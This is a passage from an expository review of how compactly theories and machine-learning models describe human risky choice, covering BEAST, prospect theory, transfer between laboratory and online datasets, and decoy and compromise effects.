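The product of these successive probabilities is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigned to the whole dataset in advance. Einsiedler (2026) explains in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that the marginal likelihood automatically penalises flexibility, because a flexible model puts prior probability on many parameter values that turn out to fit poorly.

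The pretraining experiment on choices13k allows a rough estimate of how many bits a network needs to learn. Without pretraining, the network's error was 0.039 after about 100 problems and 0.0095 after about 10,400. The estimate is the sum of the network's excess error as it learned. It is roughly 4,000 bits if the excess shrank in inverse proportion to the amount of data, or 14,000 if it shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of that amount, both far below 98,000.

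Once the bits needed for learning are subtracted, the network would save between 0.09 and 0.10 bits per choice, compared with 0.09 for the best formula, which was tested on somewhat different problems. These figures are too close to rank the two models. The bits needed for learning matter less as the dataset grows, so more data would favour the network.

The same method can measure how many bits a theory saves. Pretraining on BEAST's predictions lowered the error a lot at first and hardly at all by the end. Interpolating between the reported reductions gives a total saving of about 3,000 bits. Giving BEAST to a network that will learn from this dataset therefore shortens the total description if BEAST's rules can be written in fewer bits than that.

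### Very small networks and searched programs

Some networks predict well with only a few units, as the one with two hidden units did in the Horizon Task. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) tested such networks on six tasks in which people or animals learned from rewards. Networks with one to four units often predicted individual choices better than classic cognitive models and about as well as larger networks.

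The number of units shows how many quantities a model carries from one trial to the next, but it does not measure description length, since each unit has many weights. The finding is still good evidence that behaviour in these tasks depends on only a few remembered quantities. However, the tasks are simple, and people learn about their options by trying them, unlike in choices between fully described gambles.

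Another approach is to search for short computer programs. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro et al., 2025) used a language model to write and revise programs in an evolutionary search. The programs predicted the choices of people and two animal species in a reward-learning task better than the best existing hand-built models. A program can include loops, conditions and stored values, which makes it better suited than a single formula to choices that depend on past outcomes.

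### How few rules can cover a person's choices?

Formulas fitted to choice rates describe a population. Seror asks whether a few simple rules could cover each individual's choices. The library has eight rules without any fitted constants:

- Three of them reduce each gamble to its worst, best or most likely payoff.
- The salience rule picks the option that pays more in the combination of outcomes with the greatest contrast.
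- The regret rule minimises the largest amount a person could miss out on.
- The disappointment rule avoids the option with the larger relative drop below its most likely payoff.
- The last two rules always pick the left option or always pick the right one.

In the choice between 3 for sure and an 80% chance of 4, the salience rule favours the sure 3 because the greatest contrast is between 3 and 0. The regret rule also favours it, because someone could miss out on at most 1 by taking the sure amount, but 3 by taking the gamble. The worst-payoff and disappointment rules favour the sure 3 too, while the best-payoff and most-likely-payoff rules favour the gamble.

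To compute the rule concentration index, Seror lists the rules that would have produced each of a person's choices and assigns one of them to that choice. If s_f is the share of choices assigned to rule f, the concentration is

Σ s_f²

The index is the highest value any permitted assignment gives. If one rule covers 70% of a person's choices and another covers the rest, the concentration is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A single rule that covered every choice would give 1.

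Even random choices score well above zero, because the two side rules can cover any set of choices. For someone who picks the left option 60% of the time, these rules give a score of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Seror subtracts this mechanical floor to get the excess. The third dataset below comes from an experiment by Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu, in which 139 people each made 70 choices without repetition or feedback.

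| Dataset | People | Index | Floor | Excess | People whose index is too high for prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC18 | 686 | 0.545 | 0.517 | 0.028 | 61.5% |
| CPC15 | 279 | 0.525 | 0.519 | 0.006 | 52.0% |
| One-off choices | 139 | 0.597 | 0.582 | 0.015 | 14.4% |

The excess is small. If only two rules were in use, an increase from 0.517 to 0.545 would mean that the more common rule covered 65% of choices instead of 59%. In CPC18, 72% of people had some excess, but no one's choices all fitted one rule.

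A few rules account for most of this excess. For each number of rules, Seror chose the best set on half of the people in CPC18 and tested it on the other half, always keeping the two side rules. Salience alone kept about 40% of the excess. Salience and most likely payoff kept 71%, adding regret raised this to 82%, and adding best payoff raised it to 90%. When Seror held out half of the problems instead of half of the people, the best single rule kept only 26% on average, and the best three rules kept 75%. Salience was the best single rule in 60% of these splits.

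The index does not measure prediction, because Seror assigns the rules after seeing the choices.

### Do standard models produce the same concentration?

People who follow a standard model with some noise will also agree with simple rules much of the time. To allow for this, Seror fitted prospect theory to each person, simulated 500 sets of choices on the same problems and computed the index for each set. The test rejects prospect theory for a person if their real index is higher than in about 95% of the simulations. In CPC18, it rejected prospect theory for 62% of people. It rejected BEAST for 53%, but Seror used BEAST's published parameters instead of fitting them to each person, which makes rejection more likely.

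These rates probably overstate the evidence for simple rules. The simulations draw every choice independently, but people in CPC18 made 20 of these choices in a row on each problem and often repeated themselves. Repetition changes how often a person chooses each option in a problem, which is all the index depends on, so it can affect the index even if Seror is right that the order of choices cannot. Someone who picks one of two options at random and sticks with it for 20 rounds will choose a given option either 0 or 20 times, while independent choices at the same average rate would give about 10. Extreme values of the index therefore become more common, even if prospect theory predicts the average rates correctly.

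Two other results support this. Among the quarter of people with the lowest excess, which averaged slightly below zero, the test still rejected prospect theory for half. In CPC15, it rejected prospect theory for 52% of people, although the average excess was only 0.006. The test must therefore be detecting something besides concentration on a few rules.

When Seror also resampled the problems, so that some appeared several times in a simulation and others not at all, the rejection rate for prospect theory fell from 62% to 23%. The lower figure is safer, though with about 25 problems per person, resampling also makes real concentration harder to detect. For the one-off choices, the test rejected a model that measures gains and losses from a reference point chosen for each person for only 1.4% of people, but it has little power with 70 choices per person.

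The side rules are another reason for caution. When Seror randomly swapped the left and right labels within each problem, the average index fell to 0.502. If the swap left each person's chosen gamble unchanged, it could affect only the two side rules, because the other six ignore position. In that case, the excess depends heavily on people's tendency to choose one side, and the other six rules, including salience and regret, account for much less of their behaviour than the retention figures imply.

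### Models that could fit anything

A short formula can fit well without having found any structure. If its constants can bend it to match almost any data, a good fit says little about people, because the information has moved from the record of choices into the constants. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, measure this risk by fitting models to made-up data:

restrictiveness = average error of the fitted model on random data / average error of a baseline on the same data

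Restrictiveness ranges from 0, for a model that can match any data, to 1, for a model that fits random data no better than the baseline does.

A model's restrictiveness depends on how closely it can fit datasets, including those it can't fit exactly. Suppose a dataset consists of two numbers between 0 and 1. One model requires the second number to be larger, and another divides the square of possible pairs into a fine grid and allows only the pairs in every other cell. Each model can fit half of all datasets exactly. But every dataset lies close to an allowed cell, so the second model's restrictiveness is only 0.02, compared with 0.30 for the first.

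Fudenberg and colleagues then returned to the Zurich valuations of the 25 gambles with gains. They generated 1,000 sets of random valuations in which each value lay between the gamble's two payoffs and a clearly better gamble always had a higher value. With expected value as the baseline, three-parameter prospect theory had a restrictiveness of 0.28, meaning that it removed 72% of the baseline's error on the random valuations. It removed 95% of the avoidable error on the real ones, but its fit to random valuations shows that much of this success comes from flexibility.

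In another theory, disappointment aversion, people give extra weight to outcomes worse than the gamble's overall value. With two parameters, it removed 53% of the error on random valuations but only 27% on real ones. It is the more restrictive of the two theories, but it rules out patterns that occur in real valuations.

Parameters differ in how much accuracy and flexibility they add, so counting them would miss much of the difference between models. The versions of the two theories that Fudenberg and colleagues compared have one to three parameters, and their restrictiveness ranges from 0.28 to 0.92. The parameter that controls the curvature of probability weighting improves accuracy a lot and adds little flexibility. A version with only this parameter is more accurate and more restrictive than two of the two-parameter versions. The parameter that raises or lowers the whole weighting curve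 adds a lot of flexibility but improves accuracy only slightly.

Restrictiveness also depends on the problems used to measure it. With the same three parameters, prospect theory had a restrictiveness of 0.57 on gambles with three outcomes and 0.83 on gambles with six. Two-outcome gambles, which dominate the classic experiments, are therefore a weak test of the theory. Its good results on choices13k, where one option can have up to ten outcomes, are probably harder to explain by flexibility. However, nobody has measured its restrictiveness on those choice rates.

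### Predicting without fitting

A theory usually includes expectations about its parameters as well as a formula. Einsiedler tests how well theories predict valuations of the same 25 gambles without fitting them to the data. The method draws parameters at random, either from a distribution based on published estimates or evenly from the whole allowed range, and averages the error over 1,000 draws. The baseline prediction is the midpoint between a gamble's two payoffs. For a 95% chance of 20 francs, the baseline is 10, the expected value is 19, and the students' average valuation was 15.16.

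The table gives completeness, which is negative when a theory does worse than the midpoint.

| Theory | Fitted to the data | Drawn from published estimates | Drawn evenly from the allowed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 97% | 64% | −50% |
| Expected utility | 62% | 52% | −21% |
| Disappointment aversion | 63% | 2% | −83% |
| Expected value | 49% | – | – |

Prospect theory keeps about two thirds of its fitted completeness when its parameters come from a published meta-analysis of 166 papers instead of being fitted to the students' answers. This is strong evidence that the theory captures something stable about how people value gambles. The meta-analysis includes this dataset, but one study has little weight among so many. Someone who knows the literature starts close to the right values, so correcting them adds few bits to the model's description length.

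Without those estimates, the formula scores poorly in the last column partly because each draw counts as a separate forecast, so extreme parameter values worsen the score. A forecaster who did not know the parameters would average the predictions instead. For prospect theory, that average is 81% complete, even with parameters drawn evenly from the allowed range, compared with 30% for expected utility and 6% for disappointment aversion. The formula of prospect theory and the limits on its parameters therefore contain much of what is needed to predict the average valuations of these gambles.

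## Do models fitted to one group of choices predict another?

Held-out tests usually draw the training and test problems from the same experiment. A model can therefore score well partly by learning patterns specific to that experiment, such as how often participants click at random. Researchers remove this advantage with a transfer test, in which they fit a model to one dataset and measure its error on another with different people, problems or procedures.

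Preferences also compress further when a model fitted to one dataset works on others. Suppose a formula with eight constants describes ten datasets, and each constant takes ten bits. Stating the constants takes 80 bits if the same ones work for every dataset, and 800 if each dataset needs its own. If each dataset needs a different formula, each formula has to be stated in full.

### From the laboratory to an online marketplace

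In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested whether models trained on choices made in the laboratory predict choices made online, and vice versa. They trained some models on CPC15, which contains choices by students at two Israeli universities, and others on choices13k, which contains choices by online workers in the United States. The problems in both datasets come from nearly the same generator, so a general model of risky choice should work on both. The table shows mean squared errors on test problems.

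| Model | Training data | CPC15 | CPC18 | choices13k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | CPC15 | 0.0098 | 0.0076 | 0.0253 |
| Random forest | CPC15 | 0.0110 | 0.0162 | 0.0176 |
| Neural network, pretrained on BEAST | CPC15 | 0.0053 | 0.0064 | 0.0277 |
| Random forest | choices13k | 0.0144 | 0.0170 | 0.0103 |
| Neural network, pretrained on BEAST | choices13k | 0.0138 | 0.0156 | 0.0100 |
| Neural network, no pretraining | choices13k | 0.0194 | 0.0238 | 0.0130 |

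The network fitted to CPC15 did almost as well on CPC18, which had new people and problems but the same universities and procedure. Its error was five times as high on choices13k. In the other direction, even after training on more than 10,000 online problems, the network without pretraining predicted CPC15 worse than BEAST or a random forest fitted to CPC15's 90 training problems.

Thomas and colleagues call this pattern dataset bias. People chose differently in the two settings, and each model learned the behaviour of the people in its training data.

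Pretraining on BEAST's predictions lowered the online network's error on CPC15 from 0.0194 to 0.0138. But BEAST's parameters came from CPC15, so the pretrained network had indirectly learned from laboratory choices. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that theory helps a model transfer.

### Guessing and extra noise

Few problems appear in both datasets, so Thomas and colleagues could not compare the two groups' choices directly. Instead, they gave every problem in choices13k to both the laboratory network and the online network, and looked for features that predicted where the networks disagreed. In a linear regression, the numbers that define a problem explained only 12% of the variance in the disagreement. Adding simple summaries, such as the difference in expected value, raised this to 49%, and adding features based on psychological research raised it to 58%.

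The best single predictors all measure how clearly one option beats the other. When one option was much better, the online network's prediction was closer to 50%. The clearest cases are problems where one option stochastically dominates the other. For dominating options, 95% of the choice rates lay between 84% and 100% in CPC15 and between 62% and 97% in choices13k.

Extra noise online would produce this pattern. Thomas and colleagues therefore took the laboratory network's predicted choice rate p and added two kinds of noise:

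P = 0.5g + (1 − g) / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^f)

A share g of people choose at random, and everyone else chooses as in the laboratory but less consistently. The parameter f sets their consistency, from random choice at f = 0 to the students' level at f = 1. The estimates g = 0.276 and f = 0.624 give the following predictions.

| Laboratory choice rate | Predicted online choice rate |
|---|---|
| 42% | 46% |
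| 60% | 55% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 100% | 86% |

With this noise, the laboratory network's error on choices13k fell from 0.0277 to 0.0153, which closes 84% of the gap to the online network without pretraining and 70% of the gap to the pretrained one. The two constants take about 20 bits to state, so a very short addition lets the network apply most of what it learned in the laboratory to online choices. However, the researchers estimated both constants from choices13k, so the correction requires some online data.

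### What the noise does not explain

Even after the correction, the two networks' predictions typically differed by about nine percentage points. The noise model cannot predict a choice rate above 86%, but in some choices13k problems people chose a dominating option 97% of the time. Sampling error could explain some of those high rates, since only about 16 people faced each problem. But people may also guess less when the better option is obvious, in which case a single guessing rate for all problems is too simple.

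Pooled choice rates also cannot show whether 28% of workers always guessed or every worker guessed 28% of the time. Thomas and colleagues suggest that ordered records of individual choices could help separate differences between people from changes over time.

The cause of the noise is also unclear, because the two settings differ in several ways. The students earned 45 shekels on average and made 25 choices per problem, while the online workers earned 75 cents plus a small bonus and made five or ten. Earlier comparisons of online and laboratory participants are mixed. Thomas and colleagues cite one in which online workers behaved much like laboratory participants but more variably, and another in which online workers did better on attention checks. An experiment with the same problems and pay in both settings would show how much of the noise comes from the participants themselves.

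Dataset bias also weakens some conclusions from choices13k. Peterson and colleagues' mixture of theories learns a single rate at which people choose the dominating option, and predicts that rate for every problem that has one. The rate probably depends on how noisy the online workers' choices were, so it should be higher for students in a laboratory. The team checked its models on a second dataset, but those participants also came from an online platform.

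### BEAST-GB in unseen experiments

Plonsky and colleagues ran a harder transfer test on BEAST-GB, the combination of BEAST and boosted decision trees that won CPC18. They used the data from He, Analytis and Bhatia's comparison of choice models, which cover 15 experimental contexts. They trained BEAST-GB on 14 contexts, predicted choice rates in the remaining one, and repeated this for each context. They also removed the input that identified which dataset a problem came from.

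BEAST alone predicts choice rates badly in these data, but it orders the problems well. Decision trees rely on that order because they split problems at thresholds. Plonsky and colleagues point out that a tree could learn just as much from 1 minus each BEAST prediction. The trees could learn the right choice rates from the other contexts.

This test compared BEAST-GB with direct empirical generalisation, which uses no theory. That method predicts how people will choose in a new experiment from how often people chose each option when the same problem appeared in another experiment. This was possible for 367 of the 1,170 distinct problems, which gave 762 test cases. In the version published in 2025, Plonsky and colleagues report that BEAST-GB predicted better.

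BEAST-GB can predict choices better than people's earlier answers to the same question because those answers contain sampling error, which the model reduces by combining information from many similar problems. Its success is therefore good evidence that choices in different experiments share a lot of structure, but weaker evidence that the model can anticipate how a new group will differ. The old choice rates would be harder to beat if they came from hundreds of people per problem.

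### Economic formulas and black boxes

In *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, Liang (2025) notes that algorithms now predict bargaining, choice under uncertainty and people's future jobs and wages better than classic economic models do. But an algorithm that predicts better within one dataset may not do so in another. Andrews, Fudenberg, Liang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* by comparing expected utility and prospect theory with black boxes, which are algorithms whose fitted rules are too complicated to read.

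The data came from 44 groups of participants in 14 papers, one of which had samples from 30 countries. Every participant had stated the sure amount that a two-outcome gamble was worth to them. The economic models had one to four free parameters. The black-box models were a random forest and kernel regression, which predicts the value of a gamble from the values of similar gambles.

When the training and test data came from the same group, the black boxes predicted better in 38 of the 44 groups. Their advantage was small. Prospect theory's typical error was on average 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times.

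Andrews and colleagues then trained each model on one group and tested it on another, for all 1,892 ordered pairs. They used three measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Transfer error | The model's typical error on the new group |
| Normalised transfer error | Transfer error divided by the lowest error that any of the models reaches when fitted to the new group |
| Transfer deterioration | Transfer error divided by the same model's error when fitted to the new group |

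The forecast for a model's error on a future group is the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of its errors across the pairs. If future groups resemble the existing ones, this range will contain the new error at least 81% of the time. The upper end of the range for transfer error was about twice as high for the black boxes as for the economic models. The difference was larger for normalised error. It was largest for deterioration, which means that refitting to the new group helped the black boxes much more than it helped the economic models.

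The ranges overlap, so a black box can still predict a particular group's choices well. But in direct comparisons, the random forest's error was sometimes much higher than prospect theory's and rarely much lower. The difference shrank when the models were trained on three groups instead of one.

### New people or new gambles?

Flexibility alone does not explain these results. In the 30-country data, nearly everyone valued the same 27 gambles. When Andrews and colleagues repeated the test on these data alone, the ranges for transfer error were almost identical for economic models and black boxes. People in different countries valued the gambles differently, but this reduced the accuracy of both kinds of model about equally.

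The black-box models became less accurate than the economic models when the gambles changed. An example adapted from the paper shows why. Suppose one group values a 50% chance of winning 10 at 3. Expected utility can fit this exactly with a suitably curved utility function, and a decision tree can fit it by predicting 3 for every gamble. If a second group values the same gamble at 4, both models miss by 1. Now suppose a third group values a gamble with a 10% chance of 20 and a 90% chance of 10 at 11 on average. Expected utility predicts about 10.9, while the tree still predicts 3, even though the gamble pays at least 10.

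To check this explanation, Andrews and colleagues tried to predict the ratio of the random forest's error to prospect theory's using only features of the training and test gambles, not people's valuations. These features reduced the error in predicting the ratio by 70%. In three of the groups, all the gambles had the same two payoffs. The random forest's error averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's after training on one of these groups, compared with 1.4 times after training on any other group.

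This is strong evidence that a good formula helps researchers extrapolate from a narrow set of gambles, but weaker evidence against machine learning in general. Training on a single group is a severe test for an algorithm that starts with no assumptions about payoffs or probabilities, whereas BEAST-GB learned from 14 contexts and also used a theory.

### Gambles described in words

Outside experiments, people rarely see exact payoffs and probabilities. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) used 1,000 choice problems in which a language model had turned the numbers into words. In one problem, the options were 1 for sure and a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.23 and 2 otherwise, so the gamble always pays more. But people read only that one option was consistent but without high rewards and the other suited risk-takers who wanted a chance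 of a larger gain, so a cautious person could reasonably choose the first.

About 31 people answered each problem once, without feedback, and their bonuses depended on the hidden payoffs. Marantz and Plonsky trained models on 900 problems and tested them on the other 100. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, on these choices.

| Method | MSE | Majority choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
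| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on text and numerical problems | 0.0110 | 88% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on text | 0.0121 | 87% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on text and BEAST's predictions | 0.0123 | 85% |
| Small neural network using numerical summaries of the text | 0.0138 | 89% |
| Language model as simulated participants | 0.0170 | 87% |
| Simulated participants with personalities based on BEAST | 0.0220 | 81% |
| BEAST's features, extracted from the text by a language model | 0.0395 | 73% |

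All three attempts to add BEAST either failed to improve predictions or made them worse. On numerical problems, the ranking of the models reversed. On 104 test problems from choices13k, BEAST-GB had an error of about 0.009 and a fine-tuned GPT-4o had an error of 0.0104, although both predicted 89% of majority choices.

The poor results for BEAST do not show that people follow different principles when options are described in words. The descriptions didn't state payoffs, so a language model had to judge, for example, which option had the better worst case, and it may have judged differently from the participants. Researchers could test the theory better by asking people what payoffs and probabilities they imagine after reading each description, then giving those numbers to BEAST.

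Adding real numerical choices to GPT-4o's training lowered its error on the text problems by 0.0011. Marantz and Plonsky suggest that the two kinds of choice may share some structure. That is plausible, but such a small gain on only 100 test problems is weak evidence for it. The extra data could also have helped simply by showing the model how extreme choice rates usually are.

Much of what a model needs for these problems is knowledge of language. It has to link "consistency" to low risk before it can apply any rule about risk. Predicting the choices may therefore require a very large model even if the preferences behind them are simple.

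### Form, parameters and noise level

Noise affects valuations and choices differently, which helps explain why economic models transferred well between the 44 groups while the laboratory network failed on choices13k. When people state valuations carelessly, errors above and below the true value can cancel out when averaged. When they choose carelessly, the choice rate moves towards 50%, so a model fitted to more careful people makes predictions that are too extreme.

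A model's form seems to generalize best. A formula that combines payoffs and probabilities sensibly gives reasonable values for gambles not in the training data. BEAST's ordering of problems was also accurate in experiments where its predicted choice rates were far off.

Parameters fitted to one group of choices predict another less reliably. Refitting the economic models to a new group improved their predictions relatively little. Prospect theory predicts fairly well with published parameters, though Einsiedler found that these suit losses less well than gains. BEAST's fixed weight on expected value worked in the competitions but not in He, Analytis and Bhatia's data.

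The noise level transfers worst, at least between laboratory and online studies, but it is also the easiest part of a model to correct. Estimating just one or two constants for a new population may remove most of the error. Without that correction, noise can look like a weak preference. If 95% of people choose an option in the laboratory and 76% choose it online, a softmax choice rule with the same consistency parameter for both groups implies that the difference in value between the options is about 60% smaller for the online group, even if both groups have the same preferences.

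## How far do preferences depend on the other options and the wording?

The same people can change their preference between two products when a shop adds a third to the shelf, or when a researcher asks for a price instead of a choice, even if the level of noise stays the same. To allow for this, a model must replace v(option), the value of an option, with v(option, context). How much longer this makes the description depends on whether a simple rule connects the values in different contexts.

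### One extra term

If every option has a fixed value, a softmax choice rule gives the odds between options A and B as

P(A)/P(B) = e^(η[v(A) − v(B)])

Only A and B appear in this expression, so adding a third option cannot change the odds. Theorists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, and *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* describes it as foundational in rational choice theory.

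In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) showed each of 372 students one of three versions of a choice between beers. All versions offered a $1.90 beer with a quality rating of 65 and a $2.80 beer with a rating of 75. Two versions added a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the two beers (the target) but not worse than the other (the competitor).

| Beers on offer | Chose the $1.90 beer | Chose the $2.80 beer | Chose the decoy | Odds of $1.90 against $2.80 |
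|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two beers alone | 31% | 69% | – | 0.45 |
| With a $2.20 beer rated 65 | 43% | 55% | 2% | 0.78 |
| With a $3.10 beer rated 75 | 19% | 77% | 4% | 0.25 |

A softmax rule with fixed values would give the same odds in every row. One extra term fixes this:

v(i, C) = v(i) + θ·d(i, C)

Here C is the set of options, and d is 1 if option i dominates another option in the set and 0 if it doesn't. With η = 1, the first decoy implies a θ of 0.55 and the second a θ of 0.60. A single value of 0.58 predicts odds of 0.80 and 0.25, very close to the observed odds. For a pair of cars in the same study, the two decoys imply values of θ of 1.08 and 0.75. Each version had only about 124 students, so chance could account for much of the difference between the products.

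Without such a rule, a model would need a free value for each option in each set. It could fit any choice rates, but it would predict nothing about a new set.

### What fixed rankings can explain

The odds between two options can change even when everyone's values stay the same. Suppose half of people prefer A and half prefer B, and a shop adds S, which is almost identical to A. If the people who prefer A split evenly between A and S, the shares become 25% for A, 25% for S and 50% for B. The odds of A against B have halved, but everyone still ranks A and B as before. Amos Tversky demonstrated this similarity effect in the 1970s. A model with several types of people can describe it without making anyone's values depend on the other options.

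Fixed rankings cannot explain the beer result. If nobody's ranking changes, a new option can only take people away from the existing ones, so no existing option can gain share. This weaker requirement is called regularity. The $1.90 beer's share rose from 31% to 43%, which violates regularity, although the rise is only about two standard errors in a sample this small.

*Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) first demonstrated what researchers now call the attraction effect, in which adding a decoy raises the target's share of choices. In the study, 153 business students chose between cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera films and television sets. Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, with an increase of 16 points for television sets but only two for lotteries. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks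 later without the decoys, the difference was only three points, perhaps because many remembered and repeated their earlier answers.

A much larger test confirms the effect. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, recruited 2,293 people online, most of whom made 12 choices, each among three products. The researchers used 24 displays, which differed in the order of the options, the layout of the table, and whether people saw numbers or bar graphs. When people chose either the target or the competitor, they chose the target 60% of the time. The effect was statistically significant in 23 displays and in the same direction in the other one.

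These data also violate regularity. The target received about 57% of all choices, and the decoy received about 6%. Each product in a pair was the target half the time, so if people had fixed rankings, the target's average share could be at most 50%.

Other evidence against regularity is weaker. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, finds that similarity, attraction and compromise effects all reliably change the relative shares of the original options. But attraction and compromise effects only weakly change an option's absolute share. *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, another meta-analysis, finds violations of regularity only when the target is the higher-quality brand. So the evidence against fixed odds is strong, but the evidence against fixed rankings depends more on the products.

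### The pull of the middle

In the same study, Simonson discovered the compromise effect, in which an option gains share when it becomes the middle one. Across 11 comparisons, an option's share was on average 17.5 points higher when it was in the middle.

In the clearest case, students chose between two calculator batteries, one that lasts 12 hours with a 2% risk of corrosion and one that lasts 14 hours with a 4% risk. When the students also read about an unavailable battery that lasts 10 hours with no risk, 66% chose the 12-hour battery. When the unavailable battery lasted 16 hours with a 6% risk, only 40% did. Nobody could choose the unavailable battery, so fixed rankings cannot explain this shift.

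*A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) confirms, from 142 experimental observations, that people choose middle options significantly more often than others. But the size of the effect varies greatly. In *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect*, Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt find that it depends heavily on the design of the experiment and little on the characteristics of the sample. This helps modellers, who know the design in advance but often don't know people's characteristics.

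### Prices, frames and reminders

Preferences also depend on the method of asking. Some people choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one, which researchers call a preference reversal. Noise probably doesn't explain all of these reversals.

O'Donoghue and colleagues found that the gap between the two kinds of answer went in opposite directions in different groups, so adding a constant that made everyone more cautious in choices would improve predictions for some groups and worsen them for others.

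Asking people how much they would pay for options, instead of which one they would choose, may reduce the influence of other kinds of context, as *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* argues. One possible reason is that a person can price an option without comparing it with the others.

Wording can affect choices even when the options are identical. In a 1981 problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the sure option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. When it was described as leaving 400 to die, 22% did. Prospect theory can explain this without a new constant, because its value curve already differs between gains and losses. The only extra input it needs is the reference point that the wording suggests.

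Other framing effects have held up less well. Some early experiments suggested that people choose differently when they are asked which option to reject instead of which to take. A replication with 1,026 people and eight such problems found this effect in two problems, the opposite effect in two and no effect in four. Reminding people of what else they could buy makes them less willing to spend, but the effect averages 0.22 standard deviations across 39 experiments, compared with 0.45–0.85 in the original ones.

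### Showing people the distribution they already faced

In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, Hong, Fan and Wang changed what people saw without changing the options. Participants acted as a supplier who could aim a promotion at one of two customers, and each sale earned a fixed amount. In one problem, customer A had a 0.10 probability of buying, which the promotion would raise by 0.01. Customer B had a 0.05 probability, which it would raise by 0.05.

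These numbers imply a distribution of outcomes for each choice. Promoting to A gives an 84.5% chance of no sales, 14.9% of one and 0.6% of two. Promoting to B gives 81%, 18% and 1%. The researchers recruited 2,640 people and showed these distributions to about half of them. The rest worked from the customers' separate probabilities.

The extra information changed people's choices but did not increase their expected number of sales. The change was clearest in the 857 problems where the promotion added the same amount for either customer. People generally favoured the customer who was already more likely to buy, but this preference was much weaker among those who saw the distributions.

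That change could not have affected expected value, because both options in those problems have the same expected number of sales. The other 1,016 problems are a better test of whether the information helped, because one promotion added more than the other. Both groups favoured the better promotion about equally on average. So the display changed how people dealt with risk, but it didn't make them better at choosing the more profitable option.

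The change was also fairly easy to describe. Hong and colleagues used a 12-symbol formula, fitted to people who had not seen the distributions, to predict the choice rates of people who had. The formula's mean squared error was 0.0569, not much lower than the 0.0642 from predicting a constant rate. Adding a prospect-theory value for each displayed distribution, with five fitted constants in total, reduced the error to 0.0278.

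Only about ten people answered each version of a problem, so even a perfect model would have an error of about 0.020. By that estimate, the original formula achieved about 16% of the possible improvement over a constant prediction, and the extended one about 80%. The extension saves almost 0.1 bits per choice, or roughly 3,800 bits over the group's 39,420 choices. The five constants take about 38 bits to state, and the added formula perhaps 100 or 200 more.

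Prospect theory alone had an error of 0.0316, so it was worth keeping the original formula. People who saw the distributions seem to have used them in addition to the customers' probabilities.

### Risks that people experience

People can also learn about a risk by watching outcomes instead of reading a description. Researchers call the resulting difference in choices the description–experience gap. For example, feedback made people more willing to gamble on an 80% chance of 4, an effect BEAST represents with a single parameter.

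The effects of other options also depend on whether gambles are described or experienced. *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making* (Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, 2021) reports that the similarity effect is the same in both cases, but that with experienced gambles the compromise effect reverses, and the attraction effect shrinks, disappears or reverses.

Their explanation is that people who learn from outcomes have a less precise picture of the options. Suppose the target pays 4 with probability 0.8 and the decoy pays 4 with probability 0.7. People who read these numbers see at once that the decoy is worse. But if people instead watch each gamble play out five times, about half of them will see the decoy pay at least as often as the target. To them the decoy doesn't look worse, so it can hardly make the target look good.

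### Constructed, lawful or fragile?

Researchers disagree about what these findings show about preferences. Tversky and Simonson argue that context effects follow general laws, and they proposed two: people judge a trade-off by comparing it with others they have seen, and they avoid extreme options. Salience theory uses a single mechanism, attention to the largest contrast. According to Seror, it explains decoy effects, preference reversals and some inconsistent rankings.

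Spektor and colleagues emphasise that the effects vanish easily. In the experiments they review, attraction and compromise effects appeared when each option had its own row in a table, but when each had its own column, the attraction effect was weak and the compromise effect reversed. The attraction effect also tended to reverse when people chose very quickly. *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) reports that the effect typically disappears when people taste a drink or judge a hotel room's quality from a photo.

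These two positions imply different description lengths, because lawful context effects should need only a few constants for all settings, while fragile ones would need separate constants for each. Hasan and colleagues measured the same effect in 24 displays, so their data allow a direct comparison. They analysed 22,524 choices of either the target or the competitor, so each constant takes about 7.2 bits to state.

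| Addition to the model | Constants | Bits saved | Bits to state the constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attraction effect for all displays | 1 | 690 | 7 |
| A different effect for each order of the options | 5 | 70 | 36 |
| A different effect for numbers and graphs | 1 | 30 | 7 |
| A different effect for each type of product | 2 | 50 | 14 |
| A different effect for each table layout | 1 | 0 | 7 |
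| All interactions of order, layout and numbers or graphs | 16 | 24 | 116 |

Most of the saving comes from a single constant. The order, the type of product and the use of numbers also matter enough to justify their own constants. The layout doesn't matter enough to justify one, which fails to replicate one of the main findings behind the view that preferences are fragile. Interactions between these factors don't justify constants either, so a model can add a few separate adjustments instead of storing an effect for each display.

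The effect was weakest in the two orders that put the competitor between the target and the decoy, so the adjustments for order can be shortened further to one constant for whether the target and decoy are neighbours. This constant saves about 44 of the 70 bits. Because neighbouring options are easier to compare, this result fits *Attentional Dynamics and Context Effects* (2023), which attributes the disappearance of context effects to the comparisons that people pay attention to.

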